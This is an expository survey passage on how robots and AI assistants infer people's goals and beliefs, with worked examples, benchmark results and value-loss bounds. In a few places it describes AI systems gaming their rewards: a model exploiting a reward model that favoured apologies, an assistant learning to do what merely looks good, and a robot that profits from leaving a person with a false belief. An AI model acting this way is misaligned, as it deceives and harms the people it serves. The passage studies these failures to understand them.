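*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the choice with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees a woman stay on the pavement, although she could reach her goal equally fast by either surface. If the grass is forbidden, she had to take the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human, who simply pursues her goal, would still take the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic human, who picks actions that teach, would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes that she is literal and, starting from even odds, concludes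 that there is still a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed, which leaves it too uncertain if she is in fact teaching. A pragmatic robot (Milli and Dragan call it pedagogic) assumes that she is teaching and rules this out, which makes it too certain if she is in fact literal.

### The ranking of the four pairings

Let U(H, R) be the average payoff that a human H and a robot R earn together. The payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ for the pedagogic human and R₁ for the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff

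U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows from one premise:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human.
- H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with a literal human.

The premise is only that the human's teaching does no worse than ignoring the robot would, so she doesn't have to teach well. This premise can still be false, for example if she wrongly thinks the robot already knows her goal and skips the lesson it needs.

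It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. But these pairings involve different humans, and a designer chooses only the robot. Choosing the wrong robot loses U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) with a pedagogic human and U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) with a literal human, and the ranking doesn't determine which loss is larger. It does guarantee that the literal robot's worse result, U(H₀, R₀), is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's worse result, U(H₀, R₁). The literal robot is therefore the safer choice for a designer who wants to guard against the less favourable kind of user.

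### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on human demonstrations. Ho, Littman and colleagues first published the experiment in 2016 and describe it in *Showing versus Doing* (2026). They recruited 60 people online to move across a grid towards a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

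The teachers walked over a greater variety of safe colours. They also revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, and the revisits did not lower their own rewards. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It learned the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations, which supports the premise that a pedagogic human helps a literal robot.

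Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic robot guess the reward function from the same demonstrations. The least accurate pairing was the pragmatic robot with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate with people who were trying to teach. The pragmatic robot was the more accurate of the two with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from the robot's model of them, which came from cognitive science and used the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations.

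Some of the people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better description of 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot, so this explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to differences they haven't identified, and argue that a robot should be robust to such differences. This evidence comes from one small task, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports a similar danger in simulations, where robots lost a lot of reward by assuming that a person had thought about which type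 of feedback to give when she hadn't.

### When better prediction gives worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, in which each action follows the pedagogic model half the time and the literal model otherwise. This mixed model predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it did not infer their rewards more accurately.

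They also prove that a model can be better than another at predicting a person's actions but worse at inferring what the person wants. Their proof uses nine observations, which could describe how a woman starts making her morning drink. On three mornings she wants tea, and she starts by taking out the teapot on two of them and boiling the kettle on the other. On six mornings she wants coffee, and she starts by boiling the kettle on two of them and opening the coffee jar on the other four. Two models agree about her tea mornings but not about her coffee mornings.

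| First action | If she wants tea (both models) | If she wants coffee (model 1) | If she wants coffee (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes out the teapot | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boils the kettle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opens the coffee jar | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches what she did exactly, and gives the nine actions a probability four times as high as model 2 does (0.0033 against 0.0008). But the robot has to infer the drink from the action, starting from even odds. The teapot and the coffee jar settle the matter under both models. After the kettle, model 1 gives each drink a probability of 1/2, while model 2 gives coffee 2/3. She wanted coffee on two of the three kettle mornings, so model 1 gives her true wishes a probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and model 2 gives them (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The published proof has a cube in place of this last square, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result,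 but the claim itself is correct.)

The example depends on the robot's prior being wrong. The robot assumes she wants coffee on half of mornings, but she wants it on two in three, and model 2's mistake about her behaviour happens to compensate for this error. With the correct prior of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128.

However, a correct prior is not enough when both models are wrong. Suppose she hums on 99% of mornings whatever she wants, and 90% of the time she walks to the cupboard that holds the drink she wants. One model is right about the humming but treats her walk as random. The other is right about her walk but gives humming a probability of only 50%. The first predicts her behavior better, with a KL divergence of 0.37 compared with 0.64, but a robot using it learns nothing about which drink she wants, while a robot using the second identifies the drink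 90% of the time. This is consistent with the bound on value loss from prediction error, which limits how much a robot can lose with a model of a given error but doesn't guarantee that a model with a smaller error leads to a smaller loss.

### The person a literal robot fails

Lazarski and Fisac object to the conclusion that pragmatic robots are riskier. They argue that "regardless of modeling accuracy" such robots respond more to what humans do, and so give people more control over the outcome.

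Their block-building task has the same structure as the walk beside the grass. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. An L has one of these blocks on top and one at the side, while the other shape has both at the side. If the human puts hers at the side, a literal robot's belief in the other shape is at most 2b/(1+b), where b is its prior for that shape. This is below 1/2 when b is below 1/3, so the robot then builds an L whatever she does.

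In general, when her move is among the best for both goals, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1−b)), where k is the number of best moves for her real goal and m is the number for the rival goal. If her goal has one best move and the rival has ten, she could convince a literal robot whose prior on her real goal is anything above 1/11. The problem is therefore worst when the rival goal has few best moves.

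A pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher who wanted an L would have put her block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean the other shape, whatever the prior. Each correct block earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns −1. When b is 0.2 and both players are perfectly reliable, the four pairings earn the following.

| Robot | Human | Reward if she wants the other shape | Reward if she wants an L | Average |
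|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The 1 in the bottom row is an average. A literal human who wants an L starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then adds a second block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape and a reward of 0.

The averages match Milli and Dragan's ranking. Either wrong assumption reduces the average by 0.4, so the pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than half of people teach. That threshold depends on the prior. For b below 1/3, it is (1−3b)/(1−b), which is 78% at b = 0.1 and 14% at b = 0.3. Above 1/3, the two robots act alike.

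The pragmatic robot does better in the columns for each goal. The literal robot gives nothing to anyone who wants the other shape, even if she teaches perfectly, while the pragmatic robot's average is at least 1 for either goal and either kind of human. Milli and Dragan are right that a literal robot is safer if the danger is an unexpected kind of user and the designer cares about the average over goals, but if the danger is an unexpected goal, a pragmatic robot is safer, as Lazarski and Fisac argue. A designer who thinks it worse to fail the same minority every time than to fail more people some of the time has a reason to choose the pragmatic robot, even for people who don't teach.

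The claim that pragmatic robots help regardless of modelling accuracy is true if helping means giving the human control. In this task the pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever the human does, so her block decides the shape, whereas the literal robot changes its move to cancel hers. But a literal human doesn't know she has this control, and if she wants an L, she loses half her reward as a result. Lazarski and Fisac also expect pragmatic robots to be less overconfident, but with a literal human the pragmatic robot is more overconfident in this task. After a block at the side, the real probability of the other shape is 1/3, and the pragmatic robot treats it as certain. Their tests compare the two robots' beliefs after such a move, but do not measure the reward with a literal human.

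The task is also unusually short. Each time the human makes a move that someone who wants an L would make half the time, the literal robot's odds on the other shape double. Starting from b = 0.2, three such moves would make the robot favor the other shape, but the human gets only one.

### How reliable the teacher has to be

Lazarski and Fisac guarantee that people can correct a pragmatic robot from any prior, but only in what they call action-separable games, where every goal has its own signal at no cost. The guarantee also describes the limit in which both players are perfectly reliable.

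That limit matters because the human's reason to teach can be very weak. In the model, she plans for a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wants an L, b is 0.2 and the robot she imagines has a β of 1. Putting her block on top is then worth only 0.44 more to her than putting it at the side. If her own β is 5, she puts it on top 90% of the time. A pragmatic robot that knows this gives the other shape a probability of 0.71 after she puts a block at the side, so she can correct it. If her β is 1 and the robot knows it, the probability is only 0.31, and the robot builds an L just as the literal robot would. She can correct the pragmatic robot only if her β is above about 2.7. With a prior of 0.01, she would need a β of about 270.

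Teaching gets even harder if she imagines a more reliable robot, because a literal robot that never makes mistakes would build an L whatever she did. If the robot she imagines has a β of 10 and b is 0.2, the better move is worth only 0.0025 more to her, and she would need a β of about 860 to choose it 90% of the time.

### Inferring what a message is for

A robot can also assign a probability t to the person teaching. After a block at the side, it should then build the other shape when t is above (1−3b)/(1−b), the same threshold as before. If t is accurate, the robot gets the better of the two averages. But if t is below the threshold, the robot still fails everyone who wants the other shape, and it can't improve its estimate of t much from one block.

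In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, and the guide could see only the first. The guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "spots are worth 1". People mostly gave instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips, so the type of message was a clue to how far ahead the guide was thinking.

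Sumers and colleagues then compared simulated listeners on 2,772 messages from 99 people. The scores are the average reward per choice in future patches.

| Listener | Reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, including those with a fixed and often wrong assumption. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan, but the literal listener here is much weaker than their literal robot. If someone tells it to take a mushroom that isn't there, it chooses at random, and it never infers the person's preferences from the instruction. The pragmatic listener that inferred the number of patches did better than the literal one by 0.42 on instructions, but worse by 0.07 on descriptions,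 from which both listeners learn about rewards. So the experiment mainly shows that a robot should infer preferences from instructions. The listener that inferred the number of patches did slightly better than the one that knew it, probably because people didn't plan exactly as the model assumed.

### Overestimating what the person could have done

If a literal robot is wrong about the human, its beliefs stay too close to its prior, but a pragmatic robot that is wrong about the human can end up further from the truth than its prior was. The same asymmetry applies to other parts of the robot's model of the human.

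One assumption the robot makes about a person is the value of β, the reliability of her choices. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot measure β to underestimate it. Suppose she picks an option worth g less to her than her best one. If the robot's estimate of β is β̂, the probability it gives that choice under her true preference is at most exp(−β̂g). When g is 1, this limit is 0.37 for a β̂ of 1 but 0.007 for a β̂ of 5, so a robot with a high β̂ can nearly rule out her true preference after a single mistake. A robot with a low β̂ learns more slowly. Underestimating β is safe only if the robot's prior is reasonable, because someone with unusual wishes will need longer to convince it.

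A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but with her level of skill, the best she can do is spill 75% of the coffee. A robot that thinks she could have spilled none concludes that she likes spilling coffee. False beliefs have the same effect as a lack of skill, since a person can't choose an option she doesn't know about.

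Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs assume a perfectly rational person. If the robot's list of her options includes some she doesn't have, one of those might be better for her than what she did. The robot can then rule out her true reward and become certain of a wrong one. If the list only leaves out options she does have, her choice is still the best on the list under her true reward, so the robot can't rule that reward out. At worst, the list contains only her choice, which then fits every reward equally well, so the robot learns nothing.

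The following example shows how large the difference can be when the person is only Boltzmann-rational. Suppose she can spill either 75% or 100% of the coffee, and she spills 75%. The robot initially considers her equally likely to want to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. Spilling the whole cup lowers or raises her reward by 1, depending on which she wants, and β is 5.

| Spills the robot thinks she could have shown | Probability that she wants the cup upright, after one demonstration | After three |
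|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 75% only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0%, 75% or 100% | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0% or 75% | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

Freedman and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, to assume the person has more options rather than fewer. In their simulations, when the best option was one the person really had, adding options she lacked helped slightly on average. But the average benefit was only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, so it could easily be chance. When the best option was one she lacked, as with the coffee, adding options led to an average loss of 0.228. The most harmful kind of error, with an average loss of about 2.1, both adds options she lacked and leaves out some she had. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the robot adds a perfect demonstration she couldn't give and omits the worse one she avoided.

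Under both recommendations, the robot should therefore include options worse than what the person did. The recommendations differ only on better options. Freedman and colleagues would include these too, to make the most harmful kind of error less likely, while Jonnavittula and Losey would leave them out unless she has shown that she can choose them.

The robot can't wait for a person to show it her worse options, because she avoids them. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she has two options whose values differ by 1 and β is 5, the chance that she chooses the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their robot instead generates alternatives by adding noise to her movements, or by working out what would have happened if she had used the joystick less or changed direction less often. In a study with ten students and three tasks, it inferred the intended rewards more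 accurately than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it. But the students couldn't demonstrate the desired movement in any of the tasks, and that is the situation in which assuming full ability fails. The study didn't test people who could show exactly what they wanted, such as someone who tilts the cup on purpose to pour a little out.

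## Whether the bounds apply to real systems that infer beliefs

The losses in the kitchen example were easy to compute because the example specified how often the woman had the cupboards mixed up. A real assistant has to infer such beliefs, often with a large language model, so whether the bounds apply depends on how accurate its inferences are and how it uses them.

### How accurately current systems infer beliefs

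Many tests of belief inference use questions about a short story in which a character misses an event. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, used tasks whose results a computer can check. In their simulated households, people move objects, see what is in the rooms they enter and send each other messages. The model receives a full record of events and has to state where each person thinks each object is, or that the person doesn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 99.4% of these beliefs right, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%.

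Claude got 35.7% of beliefs wrong when the person had learned nothing new about the object and her belief should have stayed the same, compared with 7.6% when new evidence had changed her belief. GPT-6.1 Sol made more errors on the changed beliefs, getting 15.9% of them wrong, compared with 4.4% of the unchanged ones.

A model can also infer beliefs correctly and then fail to use them. In a second task, each of five people had to schedule five meetings using only what she knew about the others' calendars. Claude inferred all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but found the best plan for only 309 of them.

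The people in these tasks never forget anything and update their beliefs by fixed rules, so they are easier to predict than real people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then predicted each person's second answer from the first answer, the person's details and the comments. On a five-point scale, the average error ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. All six models failed when they also had to guess the first answer.

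There is less evidence about robots. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot watched a simulated person move around a household and estimated her beliefs. Its estimates were much closer to her beliefs than her beliefs were to the truth, but the experiment assumed that she noticed everything in view. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots attribute mental states to each other. None reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed, and only two met the review's standard of at least 100 participants.

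Some of the errors occur because the task is hard. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) compared language models with people who tracked beliefs in a conversation they could hear but not see. The people made fewer unsupported guesses than any model, but they contradicted or missed the speakers' real beliefs at least as often as the models did.

### From an accuracy score to ε

None of these scores is the prediction error ε, which is the largest L1 distance between the real and predicted probabilities of a person's actions. An accuracy score can be too pessimistic as a substitute. If a woman chooses between coffee and tea by tossing a coin, a perfect model of her guesses right only half the time, yet its ε is 0. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), people who tried to predict other users' actions on a video service had an F1 score of only about 50%. (F1 is a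 measure of accuracy that reaches 100% when a predictor makes no false alarms and misses nothing.)

Accurate predictions of average responses can also make estimates of ε too optimistic, because ε depends on the spread of people's responses. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that language models could reproduce the main effects in studies of business decisions while getting that spread wrong.

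To turn Yin and colleagues' scores into ε, one has to assume that:

- a wrong belief leads to a completely wrong prediction of the person's action, which is an L1 distance of 2, and a right belief leads to a perfect one;
- the error is the same in every history, as if GPT-6.1 Sol always gave the person's real belief a probability of 94.7%, instead of being right in most histories and wrong in the rest;
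- real people form beliefs as the simulated ones do.

Then ε is twice the error rate, and the value loss is at most εR_max/(1−γ)², which is a fraction ε/(1−γ) of the largest possible total reward.

| Model | Belief errors | ε | One decision (γ = 0) | Horizon of 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | Horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.011 | 1.1% | 11% | everything |
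| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.3% | 0.106 | 11% | everything | everything |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 0.576 | 58% | everything | everything |

So the bound gives a useful guarantee for a single decision by either of the two more accurate models, but for a ten-step task it does so only for the most accurate one. Lobel and Parr's tighter version helps a little, limiting the loss to 72% for GPT-6.1 Sol over ten steps and for Gemini over a hundred steps.

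Comparing whole conversations gives a rough check on these figures. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 models play the user in conversations about coding and writing, with goals taken from 5,000 real conversations of each type. They sorted the real and simulated conversations into 500 kinds of user behaviour and compared how often each kind occurred, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never larger than the total variation distance. The divergence between real users and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two closest matches, was 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing, compared with 0.028 and 0.020 between two groups of real users.

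The L1 distance between the real and simulated conversations is therefore at least 0.49 for coding and 0.93 for writing. If a conversation has five user turns, the errors on single turns must add up to at least this much, so ε is at least about 0.10 for coding and 0.19 for writing. At a horizon of ten steps, the basic bound guarantees nothing in either case. However, part of the distance may arise because the real and simulated users were talking to different assistants.

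### Small on average, large where beliefs are false

The assumption that the error is the same everywhere is the least realistic of the three. In one version of the calendar task, Yin and colleagues scored a procedure that copies the real calendars, as if everybody always knew the truth. This procedure is the robot that doesn't model beliefs at all. It got 98.5% of the entries right because most beliefs are true, but it got every out-of-date entry wrong and only 20% of people's complete sets of beliefs right.

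Claude's errors in the household task also cluster by type of belief. It was wrong about 9% of beliefs that matched the current state of the house, 36% of those that were out of date, and 52% of those in which the person didn't know where the object was. If a robot is certain of the wrong belief in even one history, and the right belief would lead the person to act differently, ε can be as high as 2, at which point the bound is useless even for a single decision.

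A robot's own actions can also change how accurate its belief model is. When Claude chose the route by which someone carried an object through the house, it got 94% of people's resulting beliefs right, compared with 69% when Yin and colleagues supplied the route. Gemini got all of them right in both cases. The two sets of routes gave people different things to see, so a score on one set does not reliably predict a score on the other.

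Tests with simulated people have the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how customer-service agents performed with real and simulated customers. The agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, put up with the agents' mistakes and never showed frustration.

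### Optimising against a belief model

A robot that picks the option its model rates highest out of many tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose an assistant is choosing how to answer a woman's question, and every possible answer is worth 0.5 to her. The assistant misjudges what she will believe after reading each answer, so its estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. It could instead ask her what she means, which it knows is worth 0.6.

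| Answers it considers | Chance that some answer looks better than asking | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.082 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.100 |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows. More search makes the assistant worse because it finds more of the model's mistakes, and the best-looking of 100 answers seems to be worth about 0.75. This doesn't contradict the bound, which uses the largest error anywhere. But the average error on a test set can look fine even when the robot favors the cases where the model is wrong.

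*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high predicted reward without providing the benefit that the reward should measure, as decision-making under a misspecified model. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model in training learned to exploit this and kept apologising until its training collapsed.

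The clearest test with real people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user that each copy trained with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. AI judges that were given the simulated user's goal scored the conversations out of 100. In a separate study, 283 people chose between the assistants' replies while working on a piece of writing.

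| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with the role-played user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, absent from training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Real people (share of choices won against the original) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 with the fine-tuned ones, but real people had no preference for the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues treat the user as part of the assistant's environment, as in the bound, and attribute the failure to simulated behaviour that real users don't share. The simulated users misrepresented more than people's beliefs, so the experiment tests errors in the whole human model. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one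 might exploit the errors more or less.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar pattern over the course of training. An agent trained with a simulated user that gave nearly the same responses every time. Its reward rose quickly, but its performance in tests with a different simulated user improved for a while and then got worse.

### When the assistant's words change beliefs

An assistant can also change the beliefs it is trying to infer. This alone doesn't invalidate the bound, because the person's actions can depend on everything she has seen and heard. But ε must then be small for everything the assistant might say, including things nobody has said to her before.

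Researchers have rarely tested such predictions. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, audited 113 works on systems that model other agents. Nine had a main evaluation in which a real person responded to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Only two of the nine also scored a prediction of the response, one about students' responses to a tutoring program and one about trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment. Jiang and Wang warn that they may have missed relevant studies, and they found those two only by searching for them specifically.

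Records of past conversations are a poor substitute. Jiang and Wang point out that negotiators may make concessions when they already expect agreement. A model trained on records of such negotiations learns that agreement follows concessions, but not whether a concession would help in a negotiation that is going badly.

Pohl and colleagues' experiment did have real people read comments that the researchers had chosen. All six models overestimated how often people would change their minds and underestimated the size of the changes. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. An assistant that relied on such predictions would often think it had corrected someone's belief when it hadn't.

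In the kitchen example, this mistake makes the robot fetch the wrong drink more often. The woman has a 0.9 chance of having the cupboards mixed up, and the robot tells her where the drinks really are. If it assumes that she always takes this in, it will infer that she wants the drink in whichever cupboard she walks to next. Suppose she takes it in only 30% of the time. The chance that she still has the cupboards mixed up is then 0.63, so the robot fetches the right drink 40% of the time. If it had known how often she ignores what it tells her, it would have been right 60% of the time.

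The robot would have done even better by saying nothing. While she is reliably wrong, it can infer the opposite of what her walk suggests and be right 82% of the time. Telling her the truth beats this only if she takes it in at least 89% of the time, because at lower rates the robot can't tell which cupboard she has in mind. A robot that maximizes the reward from this one drink may therefore leave her with a false belief that makes her easy to predict. That reward doesn't include the trouble the belief will cause her when she makes her own coffee.

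*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that when a user states a belief based on a false claim, language models often fact-check the claim instead of acknowledging the belief. This is a problem if the user wants the model to take notes or remember what she thinks. An instruction can suppress the fact-checking, but it could also suppress corrections she needs.

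Assistants can influence beliefs through actions as well, an ability that *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses in language models.

The bound fails if people adapt to what they know about the assistant's policy. Evaluators' preferences shifted when researchers primed them with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. If a company releases a more persuasive assistant, its users may become more sceptical of everything it tells them. The company's model of users, fitted to the old assistant, would then be wrong about how they respond to the new one. The bound also assumes that θ stays fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what a person wants.

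### Missing preferences and high stakes

The bound also requires the robot's prior over preferences to be correct, or at least close. Suppose the robot's list of possible preferences leaves out what 5% of its users want. The L1 distance between the robot's prior and the real one is then at least 0.1, which adds as much as 10% of the largest possible total reward to the bound. That may be tolerable on average, but the users in that 5% have no guarantee.

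The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Pohl and colleagues found that most of the models predicted too many neutral views and too few extreme ones. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, the simulated versions of different people behaved too much alike. A designer who used such models to list what users might want would probably underrepresent people with unusual wishes.

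The bound also grows with R_max. If the right drink has a reward of 1 and the wrong medicine has a reward of −1,000, the rewards span a range of 1,001. Even with Gemini's ε of 0.011, the bound for a single decision then allows an expected loss of about 11, or 11 times the value of the right drink. A designer can reduce R_max by keeping the robot away from the medicine cabinet, which may be easier than making its belief model a thousand times more accurate.

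### What the bounds are still good for

The bound on the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon, so a designer who can't improve the belief model can still lower the bound by having the robot check with the person more often, which keeps each plan short. The designer doesn't need to know ε exactly to do this.

Real losses can also be far smaller than the bound allows. Claude got more than a quarter of the household beliefs wrong but completed 38 of 40 household tasks when it ran them itself. Many of its errors were about objects that didn't affect the next decision, and it could send people to look for things or tell them where things were.

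The household tasks also show that belief models are useful. Yin and colleagues ran fixed scripts on 43 tasks. A script that started from what each person believed completed 42, while one that started from the objects' real locations completed 13. Instructions based on an object's real location may not help someone who doesn't know the object is there.

Better human models have usually led to better results, as in the Lunar Lander test with human data. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned simulated users of three sizes, and the larger ones were better at predicting what real users wrote. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistants trained with them beat the original assistant on 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of tasks. Using a larger model to role-play the user, without training it on real people's messages, brought no significant improvement.

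Better modeling of people does not always improve a system's results. Jiang and Wang mention a 2014 study of a tutoring program in which a model of students became better at predicting new data, but the teaching policy chosen with it earned less reward. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried four techniques that had raised language models' scores on standard tests of theory of mind. None significantly improved the models' work with simulated users on exam questions, code or documents. GPT-4o's benchmark scores for emotional support rose, but 100 people who talked with different versions of the models showed no consistent preference. The study tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which were both old by 2026.

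### A guarantee without a belief model

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* avoids the problem of an inaccurate belief model because its assistant doesn't model beliefs at all. The human and the assistant play many rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both then see the reward. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each action earns the most reward.

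The human has to follow a particular algorithm, which uses her past preferences to work out a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant. She follows her own policy and rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to discover the other. Over T rounds, the two are then guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

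This guarantee is also weak for a task of realistic length. The published formula for the shortfall leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and each player has only two actions, the guarantee exceeds zero only after about 260 million rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for the human to communicate a policy to the assistant through actions, the number falls to about 2 million. As with the other bounds, real performance could be much better.

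The requirement that the human follow an algorithm matters less if her habits are stable. Suppose the woman in the kitchen knows nothing about the algorithm and has the cupboards mixed up on nine mornings out of ten. An assistant that sees whether each drink was right will still learn to fetch coffee when she walks towards the tea, without needing to know why this works, and will come close to the best possible success rate of 82%.

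However, this approach requires the assistant to see the reward, and a real assistant usually sees only what the person says or does about the result. An assistant that treats the person's praise as the reward can learn to do whatever looks good to them, as the hovering robot hand did. Avoiding this requires a model of what the person believes has happened, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorems also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The same work proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do when an assistant influences what people want.

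### What practical assistants do instead

The simplest alternative to inferring a person's beliefs is to ask about them. To measure the most that asking could help, Yin and colleagues gave the models a correct account of each person's beliefs. All three models then correctly chose where a person would look for an object in 100% of decisions, up from 88% for Claude, 86% for Gemini and 84% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The benefit was much smaller over whole household tasks. Claude's successes out of 40 fell from 38 to 37, while Gemini's rose from 37 to 39 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 38 to 40. An assistant that asks real people would gain less, because people don't always report their beliefs accurately.

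An assistant can also let people correct its conclusions. A paper by Kim, Islam and Goel in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes SAMI, an AI agent that has introduced students with shared interests to each other in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters, and they often asked to change what it had recorded about them. In one example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as his current location. When he objects, a new version finds the step where it went wrong, changes the record and explains what it did. The paper reports no measured effect on users, but in the card-sorting study, real teachers chose more informative cards when the learner revealed its uncertainty to them.

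Keeping several models of the person partly protects against optimisation, because an action that exploits an error in one model is less likely to look good in all of them. Mehri and colleagues found that combining two simulated users with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than using either alone. In *LOGIGEN*, an agent trained with a more varied simulated user kept its performance when the user changed. Suh and colleagues gave their role-played user real opening messages and a range of personality traits, such as impatience. An assistant trained with this user beat the original assistant on 61% of benchmark tasks, compared with 55% for one trained with the plain role-played user, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won on 68%.

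Designers can also make a robot more cautious where its model is least reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that lower the predicted reward of responses with less reliable estimates, so that the system is less likely to choose them. In the example of the assistant choosing an answer, suppose its estimates are known to have a standard deviation of 0.1 and it subtracts 0.3 from each. With 100 answers to choose from, the chance that any still looks better than asking falls from almost 100% to about 0.3%. But the assistant would also ask when one of the answers really was better, unless that answer looked better by more than 0.3 before the subtraction.
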